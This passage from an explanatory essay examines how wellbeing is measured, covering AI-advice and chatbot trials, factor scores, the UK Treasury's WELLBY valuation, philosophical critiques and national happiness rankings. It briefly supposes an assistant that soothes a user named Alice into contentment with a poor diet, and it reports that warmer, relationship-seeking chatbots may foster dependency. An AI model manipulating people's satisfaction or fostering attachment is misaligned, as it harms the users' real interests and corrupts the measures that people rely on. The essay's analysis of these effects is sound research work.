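Someone still has to choose what the control group does. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the controls talked about hobbies. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on wellbeing than the controls, relative to where each group had started. (This is a small gap if one point is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores.) Luettgau and colleagues describe this in their abstract as advice temporarily reducing wellbeing, and in their discussion section as the hobby conversation temporarily raising it. The result fits both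 descriptions, but only the first sounds like a reason to avoid asking an AI for advice.

The trial had no group that talked to a friend, a counsellor or nobody at all. Its controls suited the researchers' question, which was whether discussing a problem with a friendly AI adds anything to the pleasure of chatting with it. But someone wondering whether to ask an AI about her marriage probably isn't choosing between that and a chat about pottery. If she would otherwise lie awake, or wait four months for a counsellor, she can't learn from the trial whether asking the AI would be better.

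The averages could also miss people who did badly, so the researchers counted how many moved into the clinical range on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Between 6 and 8 per cent did, with no meaningful difference between the groups. Without the controls, these cases would look like evidence that AI advice makes people ill.

Training on such outcomes is also difficult because RLHF-style training needs a score for each conversation, and one person's change over three weeks gives very little information about whether the assistant advised her well. Of the three instructions, only giving the model people's questionnaire answers made a difference, raising their wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 compared with the other advice groups. People's scores at different times correlated at 0.89 or more. If one point is one standard deviation, ordinary changes in one person's score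 have a standard deviation of up to about 0.47, roughly nine times the effect. The trial could detect the effect because it averaged over about a thousand people on each side of the comparison.

### Ninety questions and one number

The wellbeing score combines 90 questions from about ten questionnaires, which cover depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, feelings about work, social life and general wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues merged them by *factor analysis*, a method for estimating a hidden quantity that would explain why people's answers to different questions rise and fall together. For question *j*, the model is

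answer_j = λ_j × F + e_j

where F is the hidden quantity, λ_j (the *loading*) is how closely the question tracks it, and e_j is everything else that affects the answer. If the answers are standardised, the correlation between two questions should equal the product of their loadings. The software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations.

Suppose researchers ask about cheerfulness, energy and friendship. Cheerfulness correlates with energy at 0.56 and with friendship at 0.24, and energy correlates with friendship at 0.21. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 reproduce these figures exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The usual formulas estimate a person's F by weighting each answer in proportion to λ / (1 − λ²), where λ is the answer's loading. The next table applies these weights to Ruth's changes, measured in standard deviations.

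| Question | Loading | Ruth's change | Weight from the loadings | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness | 0.8 | +0.5 | 57% | 33% |
| Energy | 0.7 | +0.2 | 35% | 33% |
| Friendship | 0.3 | −2.0 | 8% | 33% |
| Ruth's overall change | | | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Ruth is better off by the factor score but worse off with equal weights. Friendship gets only 8 per cent of the weight because people's answers about friends don't predict their cheerfulness and energy very well. It would still get 8 per cent if everyone in the sample thought friendship was the most important thing in life, because the calculation doesn't use their views about what matters.

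The choice of questions also affects the weights. Adding ten questions about mood would make the hidden quantity more like mood, because the answers would correlate strongly with one another. In the trial, two of the 90 questions came from the depression questionnaire and fifteen from a scale of social wellbeing. Those counts reflect the questionnaires' lengths, which have little to do with how bad depression is.

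Luettgau and colleagues had good reasons for using a single score. Their questionnaires overlap; poor sleep, for example, is also a symptom of depression. A single score also removes the temptation to report whichever of ten results looks most interesting. They calculated the loadings from the answers people gave before the conversation and kept them fixed afterwards, so talking to the AI could not change the loadings. The score is a sensible way to detect whether a conversation had a broad effect on how people were doing.

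Treating the score as the standard of good advice requires an additional judgment. In the invented case, if an assistant were trained to raise the score, a gain in cheerfulness would offset a loss of friendship about seven times as large. Nobody proposed or defended that ratio. Researchers who measure the burden of disease also need weights, but they get them by asking people to compare states of health, and readers can examine the weights and object. A developer who adopts a factor score also accepts a set of weights, although they look like a technical detail.

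The Institute's researchers also told the software to find exactly one factor, which accounted for 27.3 per cent of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some will come from people like Ruth, whose lives are going well in one respect and badly in another, which a single number can't show.

### A month with a warmer machine

A single conversation can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this later period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using Llama-3.1-70B. They made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking of their five versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the least was formal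 and impersonal.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90 per cent of those who started reached the final session. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomised which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The figures below compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial.

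| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | +7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | Mood gain faded |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Compared at the end, allowing for starting level |
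| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) | Compared at the end, allowing for starting level |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) | Compared at the end, allowing for starting level |

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but most of that advantage had gone by the twentieth, which corrected any forecast based on the first ratings. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues argue that training on them overstates how much people will like a warm personality in the long run. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial of relationship advice at Google DeepMind with 992 participants. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them depended more on how long they had been talking to it than on whether it used their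 personal information.

But participants kept wanting to use the AI even as they enjoyed it less. About 23 per cent liked it less as the weeks passed while feeling sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

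At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, and 44 per cent did it. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. A company would probably consider a customer who stays to say goodbye satisfied. As behaviour, saying goodbye resembles keeping the television instead of returning it, yet the month of conversations had no detectable health benefit. Economists have examined the same gap between use and benefit by paying people to leave Facebook.

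Whether the growing attachment is bad depends partly on one's theory of wellbeing. Sadness at parting is normal between friends, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment often deepens in good relationships after the excitement fades. They think this case is different because people also felt less understood by the AI over the weeks and their health didn't improve. A hedonist would put most weight on the shrinking mood gains. On a desire theory, people who want to keep talking and can do so are getting something of value, unless the desire itself is defective.

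Whether personal conversations appear harmful also depends on the comparison group. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group was about the same (0.01 higher), while the policy group was 0.09 higher. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better for them. This is plausible, but the comparison between the two trials wasn't randomized.

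Unlike Luettgau and colleagues, this team kept two scores. Their factor analysis of 23 questions produced one factor for emotional health and another for social health, which correlated at 0.39. An AI that cheered people up but left them with fewer friendships would raise the emotional score and lower the social one, and someone would have to decide openly which mattered more.

### A year on Character.AI

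Researchers can follow people for longer by surveying those who already use an AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users at the end, when heavier use went with lower wellbeing. Through this continued use, someone who started one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later. The figures for using the characters as companions and for confiding in them were about 0.02. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link.

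Zhang and colleagues adjusted for wellbeing at the start, age, gender and relationship status. But they did not assign anyone to use Character.AI, and they measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A user whose closest friend moved away during the study might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to the characters more. The data would look the same as if talking to the characters had led her to see fewer people and feel worse.

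The other weakness is that only 37.1 per cent of the original participants came back. Most of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment site, so the researchers couldn't reach them. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start than those who didn't, and had used the chatbots less intensively. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction based on who was likely to return, but it can't fully account for unrecorded reasons. For example, some people may have left Prolific because their lives had become much better or worse. Dropout could hardly have affected the result of the Institute's trial, where 95 per cent returned.

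The survey and the trials do not contradict each other. An effect of 0.03 is well within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not rule out for emotional health. A year of heavy use might also have effects that a month of ten-minute sessions does not. The survey is a reason to run a longer trial, but it is weak evidence that companions make people worse off.

Zhang and colleagues score wellbeing as the plain average of six answers, three about life satisfaction, feeling good and feeling bad, and three about loneliness, belonging and having people who offer support. Relationships with other people therefore make up half of the score, so someone who sees fewer people is likely to score lower partly because of which questions were asked. A reader who thinks a contented person with few friends is doing well could drop the three relationship questions and rank some users quite differently using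 the remaining answers.

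## Life satisfaction as a unit of value in British public spending

The researchers who surveyed Character.AI users had to decide how much loneliness should count against contentment. The British government leaves that decision to the people it surveys. It asks them one question, about how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, and puts a price on changes in their answers so that officials can compare projects such as a counselling service and a flood barrier.

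### From an answer to a sum of money

The Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how departments can use the answers when they assess spending proposals. The unit is the *WELLBY*, which is one point of life satisfaction on this scale for one person for one year. The Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

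One point is a large change for a whole population. According to the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2026* (2026), the UK average was 7.66 before the pandemic, 7.45 in 2023 and 7.51 in 2025. Individual scores can change more. The Treasury cites research in which becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, beyond the effect of lost wages, and going from moderate to mild loneliness raises it by 0.7. At £13,000 a point, a year of unemployment costs £5,980 in lost satisfaction, and a year of mild rather than moderate loneliness is worth £9,100.

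Suppose a council wants to spend £2.2 million on a befriending scheme for 500 people. A randomised trial found that a similar scheme raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the same effect the Treasury uses in its worked example. The appraisal goes as follows, with all figures in 2019 prices.

1. The gain for each person in each year is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600.
2. The Treasury discounts future wellbeing at 1.5 per cent a year, so the second year counts as £2,600 / 1.015 = £2,562, and each person's total is £5,162.
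3. For 500 people the benefit is £2.58 million, which exceeds the cost by £0.38 million.

| Value of a WELLBY | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £1.99 million | −£0.21 million |
| £13,000 | £2.58 million | £0.38 million |
| £16,000 | £3.18 million | £0.98 million |

The trial supplies the 0.2, but whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on the price of a WELLBY. Officials also have to update this price for inflation since 2019 and multiply it by the ratio of current to 2019 real national income per person, raised to the power 1.3. The exponent allows for an extra pound mattering less as people get richer. If prices had risen by 25 per cent and real income per person by 2 per cent, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700.

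The 2021 figure is still the official one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the appraisal manual that departments must follow for significant spending, defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She announced no new figure in her reply, recorded in Parliament's Hansard as *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The Scottish Government has used the same method to value moves from unemployment into work.

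### Where the £13,000 comes from

The Treasury calculated two prices and took the midpoint. It based the lower one on its existing value for a *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. To convert this into WELLBYs, officials needed to know how many points of life satisfaction separate full health from a state as bad as death. People without health problems average about 8, and a small British survey suggested that people become indifferent between living and dying at about 2. The officials thought 2 might be too high, partly because more people answer 2 or lower than take their own lives, so they assumed 1 instead. That gives £70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023. Using the survey's 2 would have given £11,693.

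The monetary value of the QALY comes in turn from research on what people say they would pay to protect their lives and health. So part of the monetary value given to wellbeing still comes from answers to hypothetical questions, even though wellbeing measures are meant to replace people's guesses about the future with their experience.

The Treasury based the higher price on a study of how income affects life satisfaction. Converted to the 0 to 10 scale, the study's result implies that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, so a 1 per cent rise in income adds about 0.0196 points. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1 per cent is £307. Dividing £307 by 0.0196 gives about £15,650 per point, which the Treasury rounds to £16,000.

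This calculation applies to small changes. Under the same formula, someone on average earnings would give up £12,258 a year to gain a whole point of life satisfaction, but would need £20,417 a year to make up for losing one. The Treasury prefers to use the sum that would return people to where they started, reasoning that people have a right to the status quo. It suggests this calculation as an extra check when an effect exceeds about half a point. For ordinary use, it recommends a single price for gains and losses.

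The formula also implies different prices for rich and poor. If what people would pay for a small improvement is scaled up to a full point, the figure is about £7,700 for someone earning £15,000 and about £30,600 for someone earning £60,000. The Treasury applies £13,000 to everyone, for reasons of equity. This is attractive because it prevents officials from favouring rich districts on the grounds that their residents could pay more, but it is a judgment about fairness that the income data do not contain. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets out the criteria for choosing a method, including ease of use and avoiding disadvantage to particular groups.

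### Letting people judge their own lives

A defender of the WELLBY can reply that these judgments concern only its price, and that the benefit itself, the 0.2, does not depend on any official's opinion about how people ought to live. An official who measured the befriending scheme with a list of goods would have to decide whether friendship belonged on the list and how much it counted against sleep or money. With life satisfaction, each person makes that decision. When Ruth answers 8, she has already weighed her salary against her lost evenings with friends, giving each the importance she thinks right. People with very different lives, such as a monk and a banker, can both answer 9. Clark and colleagues, whom Plant quotes, call the measure "democratic" because people assess their lives by what they themselves consider important.

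The measure also makes flattery difficult. The AI Security Institute asked its participants directly about the advice they had followed, whereas people in a general household survey say how satisfied they are with their lives without knowing which policy their answers will later help assess. Researchers then look for statistical relationships between satisfaction and circumstances, so respondents don't have to know why they are more satisfied.

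The method can also correct bad forecasts. The Treasury gives an example from the company Anglian Water. Asking customers about reducing the risk of sewage flooding their homes produced a value of £101,500 per property. Comparing the life satisfaction of customers who had and hadn't experienced such floods produced £145,220. The second figure draws on the experience of people who have been flooded, and those who haven't may underestimate how bad it is. However, the first method valued a lower risk and the second an actual flood, and flooded households may differ from others in ways nobody recorded.

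People seem able to do what the question requires. Plant reports response rates of 96 to 99 per cent, and cites evidence that people who report low job satisfaction are more likely to leave their jobs later. Arbitrary answers would be unlikely to predict what people do.

This defence rebuts the charge that officials impose their own list of goods, but it doesn't cover what they do with people's answers. The WELLBY implies that a gain of 0.1 for ten people is as good as a gain of 1 for one person. Ruth judged her own life, but nobody asked her whether she agreed with that. Officials also had to choose life satisfaction over the Office for National Statistics' other questions, about happiness yesterday, anxiety yesterday and whether the things one does are worthwhile. Some researchers would prefer an index of several questions.

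### An observation or a verdict

The Treasury's guidance treats Ruth's 8 as both evidence of her feelings and her verdict on her life. It first says that wellbeing is about how people feel, but it also says that many analysts prefer life satisfaction because it combines emotions with people's assessment of how their lives compare with their aspirations, their goals and other people's achievements. On the second account, Ruth's score could fall if her sister got a better job.

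Plant argues that wellbeing can consist in life satisfaction only if life satisfaction matters as a judgment. If being satisfied with one's life is good because it feels pleasant, then every other pleasant feeling is good for the same reason. This is hedonism, and it implies that a government should measure all pleasant feelings, not only those people have when they think about their lives as a whole. Anyone who thinks the judgment matters in itself needs a different reason, and the only one Plant finds in the literature is *subjectivism*, the view that each person has the authority to decide what makes her life go well. The same idea makes the self-judgment defence appealing, so an objection to subjectivism is also an objection to that defence.

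Plant first sets aside two objections from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. The first is that people have no principled way to add up the good and bad things in a life, so any total will be largely arbitrary. Plant answers that a subjectivist doesn't need one, because people may add things up however they like. The second is that satisfaction shows only whether a life is good enough, and someone might be satisfied with a life that she thinks is going badly. Plant replies that people give graded answers, and that on the life satisfaction theory nobody can judge her life to be going well and badly at once. These answers defend the theory better than the survey, because a government that pays £13,000 for a point of life satisfaction has reason to care whether the respondent would have added things up differently the next morning.

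His own main objection, which he calls *whimsicality*, is that a person's score can change when only their opinion has changed. He imagines someone who decides that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. He has, so he concludes that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, which he isn't, and concludes that his life could not be going worse. According to the life satisfaction theory, he has fallen from the greatest possible wellbeing to the least, although nothing has happened to him. The theory also implies that anyone could easily have a perfect life by lowering their standards, without finding a better job or falling in love.

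Plant considers several replies:

- Real people don't change their minds like this. He answers that a theory of wellbeing has to give the right result in imagined cases too, and that if the theory were true, people would have good reason to start.
- The philosopher Wayne Sumner requires a verdict to be informed and the person's own. Someone whose contentment depends on not knowing about a partner's affairs isn't doing well, and neither is someone who has been manipulated into contentment. Plant grants that a subjectivist can accept such rules about how people reach a verdict. But a well-informed person whom nobody has manipulated could still decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.
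- People might have to believe sincerely in the standards they use. Plant then describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't shake the belief that homosexuality is wrong, though he would like to. If sincere belief decides the matter, his life is going badly because of a standard he wishes he didn't hold, and it is hard to see in what sense he has authority over his own wellbeing.

The subjectivist could rule out foolish standards, but someone would have to decide which standards are foolish, and the respondent would no longer have the final say. Plant thinks the solution is to accept that people judge their lives to be going well because their lives are going well, which means a judgment can be mistaken. Ruth's 8 would then go back to being evidence of something else, and someone would have to say what that something is.

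If some people raise their standards while others lower theirs, the changes will largely cancel out in a national average, so the practical danger is smaller than the philosophical one. They won't cancel out if something shifts everyone's standards in the same direction. If a government persuaded a million people to expect less from life, and their answers rose by 0.1 for a year, the Treasury's method would value the result at £1.3 billion, the same as if better housing had caused the rise. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into contentment with a poor diet, would also raise the total. Sumner's condition would exclude judgments produced by manipulation, but the survey records only the score, not how the person arrived at it. Scores can also recover because people get used to a hardship that hasn't gone away.

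### Infants, dogs and people nobody surveyed

Plant also objects that the theory implies too few creatures have wellbeing. To judge its whole life, a creature needs a sense of itself over time and a standard to compare its life with. Infants, most animals and some people with cognitive disabilities have neither. If wellbeing consists in that judgment, nothing can go better or worse for them. In Plant's example, someone sets fire to a dog to keep warm. The dog howls, but the theory implies that it is no worse off, because it has no view of its life as a whole.

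Subjectivists might claim that all sentient creatures judge their lives, but Plant doubts this because few species even recognise themselves in a mirror. They might instead ask how a dog would judge its life if it could. But a dog able to answer would be a different creature with a different point of view, and one could equally ask how Mount Everest would judge its existence. A more natural suggestion is to count happiness for everyone, and also life satisfaction for those who can judge their lives. Plant objects that this makes happiness good for people whether or not they think so, which subjectivism denies. Life satisfaction surveys would also no longer be a complete measure of wellbeing. The remaining option is to accept the conclusion about infants and animals, which might be reasonable if the theory were otherwise well supported, but Plant thinks whimsicality has already weakened it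 too much.

The survey behind Britain's national estimates has a similar gap, because it covers only people aged 16 and over and leaves out those in care homes and prisons. Officials can fill part of the gap with other evidence, such as surveys in which children rate their satisfaction, but babies cannot answer a survey. To appraise a programme for newborns, someone has to choose another standard, such as health or development.

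Plant recommends that governments keep using life satisfaction surveys while researchers look for something better. He assumes that the answers capture something important about how well people's lives are going. His objections count against treating the score as conclusive about whether people are better off.

### When five is more than four and a half

Even people who accept each person's verdict usually don't know the *reporting function*, the rule by which a person turns an inner level of wellbeing into a number on a survey scale. The Treasury acknowledges that its method assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as large a gain as going from 7 to 8. The method also assumes that a one-point change is the same size for everybody.

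Suppose two groups have two people each. In group A both answer 5, and in group B one answers 2 and the other 7. Suppose true wellbeing grows as the square of the answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 and 5 | 2 and 7 |
| Average answer | 5 | 4.5 |
| Answers squared | 25 and 25 | 4 and 49 |
| Average true wellbeing | 25 | 26.5 |

Group A has the higher average on the survey but the lower average in actual life satisfaction, even though everyone understood the question and answered honestly. The steps near the top of the scale represent larger differences in satisfaction than those near the bottom, so the survey understates how well the person who answered 7 is doing. The four answers fall in the same order on both measures, so the answers alone can't show which column of averages is correct.

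The effect on public spending could be considerable. If wellbeing equals the square of the reported life satisfaction score, going from 7 to 8 adds 15 units of wellbeing and going from 2 to 3 adds only 5. The Treasury assigns a WELLBY the same monetary value in both cases, so it would be overpaying to help people with low scores relative to people with high scores. If each point instead represents more wellbeing at the low end of the scale, the Treasury would be underpaying to help people with low scores.

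The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang turned this possibility into a general criticism in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019). *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) summarises Bond and Lang's result as showing that a researcher can reverse virtually any finding from such scales by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, without changing the order of the answers. Only strong assumptions about how people use the scale would rule this out.

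Part of the problem is that each number covers a range of wellbeing. Suppose ten people all have a wellbeing of 7.4 and round it to 7. A policy raises one of them to 7.6, so she now answers 8, and lowers the other nine to 6.6, so they still answer 7. The average answer rises by 0.1 while average wellbeing falls by 0.7. This example is contrived, but a survey that accepts only whole numbers could not detect the fall.

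### How people use the scale

One reply is that people probably use the scale in equal steps because they expect others to do the same. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, bases this argument on two ideas. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation cooperate to be understood. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing the most obvious option. When Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station.

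A respondent who wants the researcher to understand her 7 has a similar problem, since she can't ask other respondents what they mean by theirs. Plant hypothesizes that she treats 0 and 10 as the lowest and highest levels of satisfaction that occur in practice and spaces the numbers evenly between them, as on familiar scales for height and weight. If most people do this, their answers will be comparable.

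Plant also explains why a large sample isn't enough by itself. If some people give high scores freely and others sparingly, the differences may average out. But if everyone's scores follow the same curve, averaging won't remove it, just as a million raters with the same bias would not correct a reward model. Plant gives a plausible reason to expect a straight line instead, and presents his account as a hypothesis to test. The account is easier to believe for a feeling, which people may experience as stronger or weaker, than for a judgment that covers both a career and a marriage.

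Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how people use the scales and how much it matters. They devised a measure of how far a stretched scale departs from equal steps, from 0 for none to 1 for the most extreme. In their experiments, people departed from equal steps only mildly. Kaiser and Lepinteur took their highest estimate as the limit of plausible scale use. They then reproduced the results of 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and calculated how much stretching it would take to reverse each of the 3,430 estimates of main interest.

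About 60 per cent of the results could change sign if any stretching was allowed, but only about 20 per cent could within the plausible limit. The result in the example above can reverse because more people in B than in A answer at or below each cut-off from 2 to 4, while more people in A do at 5 and 6. Stretching the upper part of the scale therefore helps B, and stretching the lower part helps A. If B's answers were 2 and 5 instead, A would be ahead or level at every cut-off, and no stretching could put B in front. Even with the original answers, a slight stretch doesn't reverse the result. Raising the answers to the power 1.5 leaves A ahead, and B overtakes only at a power of about 1.75.

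The finding that about 40 per cent of results can't be reversed seems to contradict Bond and Lang, but Kaiser and Lepinteur add an assumption. They assume that differences among people who give the same answer don't both oppose and outweigh the differences between answers, which excludes cases like the ten people at 7.4. They offer evidence for this assumption and concede that without it the sign of almost any result would again be in doubt. Their results make it hard to dismiss happiness research as a whole. A critic now needs to show that a particular finding can be reversed by mild stretching of the scale, or that people who give the same answer differ in the way the assumption rules out.

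Putting prices on the results is harder to justify. A department can judge from the sign of an estimate whether unemployment is bad for people, but an appraisal needs the size of that effect relative to other things. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the rate of exchange between unemployment and income could vary about tenfold, depending on which plausible assumption is made about how people use the scale. The Treasury's higher price for a WELLBY is also a rate of exchange between satisfaction and income, and its lower price assumes that the seven steps from 1 to 8 are equal. Its published range of £10,000 to £16,000 looks narrow by comparison. For the befriending scheme, this evidence would support the claim that participants benefited much more strongly than it would support the figure of £2.58 million.

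Even if the steps on the scale are equal for each person, a step may not mean the same amount to different people. One respondent might reserve 10 for a life of unbroken joy while another gives it to any life without serious complaints. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues studied such differences in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), using calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale. The researchers found substantial differences that were related to demographic characteristics, so they would not average out between groups. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses but not others.

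How much this matters depends on whether levels or changes are being compared. If Ruth's answers are always two points higher than her neighbour's for the same level of wellbeing, comparing their levels will mislead, but a one-point gain is still the same improvement for both. If each point on the neighbour's scale represents twice as much wellbeing as a point on Ruth's, even their gains aren't comparable. Appraisals usually compare changes, which only the second difference distorts.

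A randomised trial spreads both kinds of respondent evenly between its groups, but it can't correct for a programme that changes how people use the scale. Someone who has made close friends through the befriending scheme may realise how good life can be and raise her standard for a 9 or 10. She might then answer 7 both before and after, although she is much better off. If researchers asked her at the end to rate her earlier life again on her present scale, she might call it a 5. They would then have to decide whether to trust her original answer or the one from memory.

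## Rival rankings of national wellbeing

Officials who appraise a befriending scheme mostly compare changes in people's answers. Researchers who rank countries compare levels, so a country can rank higher or lower because its people use the scale differently. Rankings also depend on what researchers choose to ask. The Nordic countries lead the world on one well-known measure, while on another Indonesia comes first and Sweden is in the lower half.

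### Finland or Indonesia

The Wellbeing Research Centre at the University of Oxford publishes the better-known ranking each year in the World Happiness Report. Its editors use the *Cantril ladder*, a question the polling company Gallup asks around the world. Respondents imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and say which step they are on. The Happier Lives Institute's summary, *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), lists the latest scores, which average answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland leads with 7.764, followed by Iceland (7.540), Denmark (7.539), Costa Rica (7.439) and Sweden (7.255).

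The ranking covers 147 countries and more than 100,000 people. Bonner (2026), in *A Nordic nation is the world's happiest country for the ninth year*, says that researchers use six factors, including income per person and life expectancy, to help explain differences between countries. Nation Thailand's *Finland tops world happiness rankings again as Thailand slips to 52nd* (2026) mistakenly treats these factors as part of the score. A country that doubled its income would rise only if its people then rated their lives higher on the ladder.

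The rival list comes from the Global Flourishing Study, a survey that Gallup carried out mainly in 2023. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, report the answers of 202,898 people in 22 countries. They use a *flourishing index*, which combines answers to two questions on each of several domains of life into one score.

| Domain | What the two questions ask about |
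|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy one usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things one does are worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character | Whether one always acts to promote good; whether one can always give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships; whether they are as satisfying as one would want |
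| Financial security | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

People answer each question from 0 to 10, and the index is the plain average of the twelve answers. VanderWeele and colleagues also publish a version without the two money questions, because they take no position on whether financial security is part of wellbeing or only a means to it.

| Country | Place on the 2026 ladder (of 147) | Index without money (place of 22) | Index with money (place of 22) |
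|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5th | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Israel | 8th | 8.00 (4th) | 7.87 (2nd) |
| United States | 23rd | 7.18 (15th) | 7.11 (12th) |
| United Kingdom | 29th | 6.88 (20th) | 6.79 (20th) |
| Philippines | 56th | 8.11 (3rd) | 7.71 (3rd) |
| Japan | 61st | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |
| Indonesia | 87th | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |

Mexico comes second without the money questions (8.19) and fourth with them (7.64). It was in the ladder's top ten the year before, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress.ua's *Фінляндія знову очолила рейтинг найщасливіших країн світу*. Israel does well on both measures. Finland, Iceland, Denmark and Costa Rica did not take part in the Global Flourishing Study, so Sweden is the only Nordic country that can be compared directly. The two measures differ most on Indonesia. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against calling their list a ranking,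 because translations, interview methods and people's use of the scale differ between countries.

### One question or twelve

In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, VanderWeele and Johnson argued for measuring wellbeing with several questions because no single question can capture it. They and their colleagues repeat the point in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), where they call flourishing "irreducibly multidimensional" and accept that every measure of it, including their own, is partial. A single number would not show, for example, that someone is healthy but has no friends.

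The editors of the World Happiness Report replied in the same journal in February 2026 with *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). They object that most of the index's components, such as health, money and relationships, are causes of wellbeing and not wellbeing itself. They would measure how people rate their lives overall, then use statistics to find out how much each cause contributes.

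Whether friendship is only a cause of wellbeing depends on one's theory of wellbeing, since an objective list theory counts it as a good in itself. Suppose that after her move Ruth's satisfaction rises from 7 to 8, her two answers about relationships fall from 8 to 4, her two answers about money rise from 6 to 9, and her other seven answers stay the same. Her score rises by 1 on the single satisfaction question, but falls by 0.08 on the twelve-question index and by 0.7 on the ten-question version. Treating the satisfaction score as her wellbeing and the other answers as its causes already requires a judgment about what matters.

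Helliwell and colleagues also say that every index reflects what its creators think most important, whereas a single question leaves the weighing to respondents. They are right about indexes, even those with equal weights, because the weights still depend on how researchers divide life into categories. The ten-question version has one question on physical health, two on relationships and seven on the mind in a broad sense. VanderWeele and colleagues mention a simpler division, from the World Health Organization's definition of health, into physical, mental and social wellbeing. Giving those three equal shares would raise the weight on physical health from 10 to 33 per cent and cut the weight on the mind from 70 to 33. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that there is no unique way to divide wellbeing.

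The choice of questions matters too. Someone who knows she is sometimes selfish will score lower on a question about whether she *always* acts to promote good than a neighbour who is less honest with himself. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* presents another flourishing index, which combines data from 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. New Zealand, Ireland and Australia take the top three places, while Denmark is 13th and Finland 22nd. On VanderWeele and colleagues' index, with the money questions included, Australia is 16th of 22. The two indices use different surveys and years, which may explain some of the gap, but they give very different impressions of whether Australians flourish.

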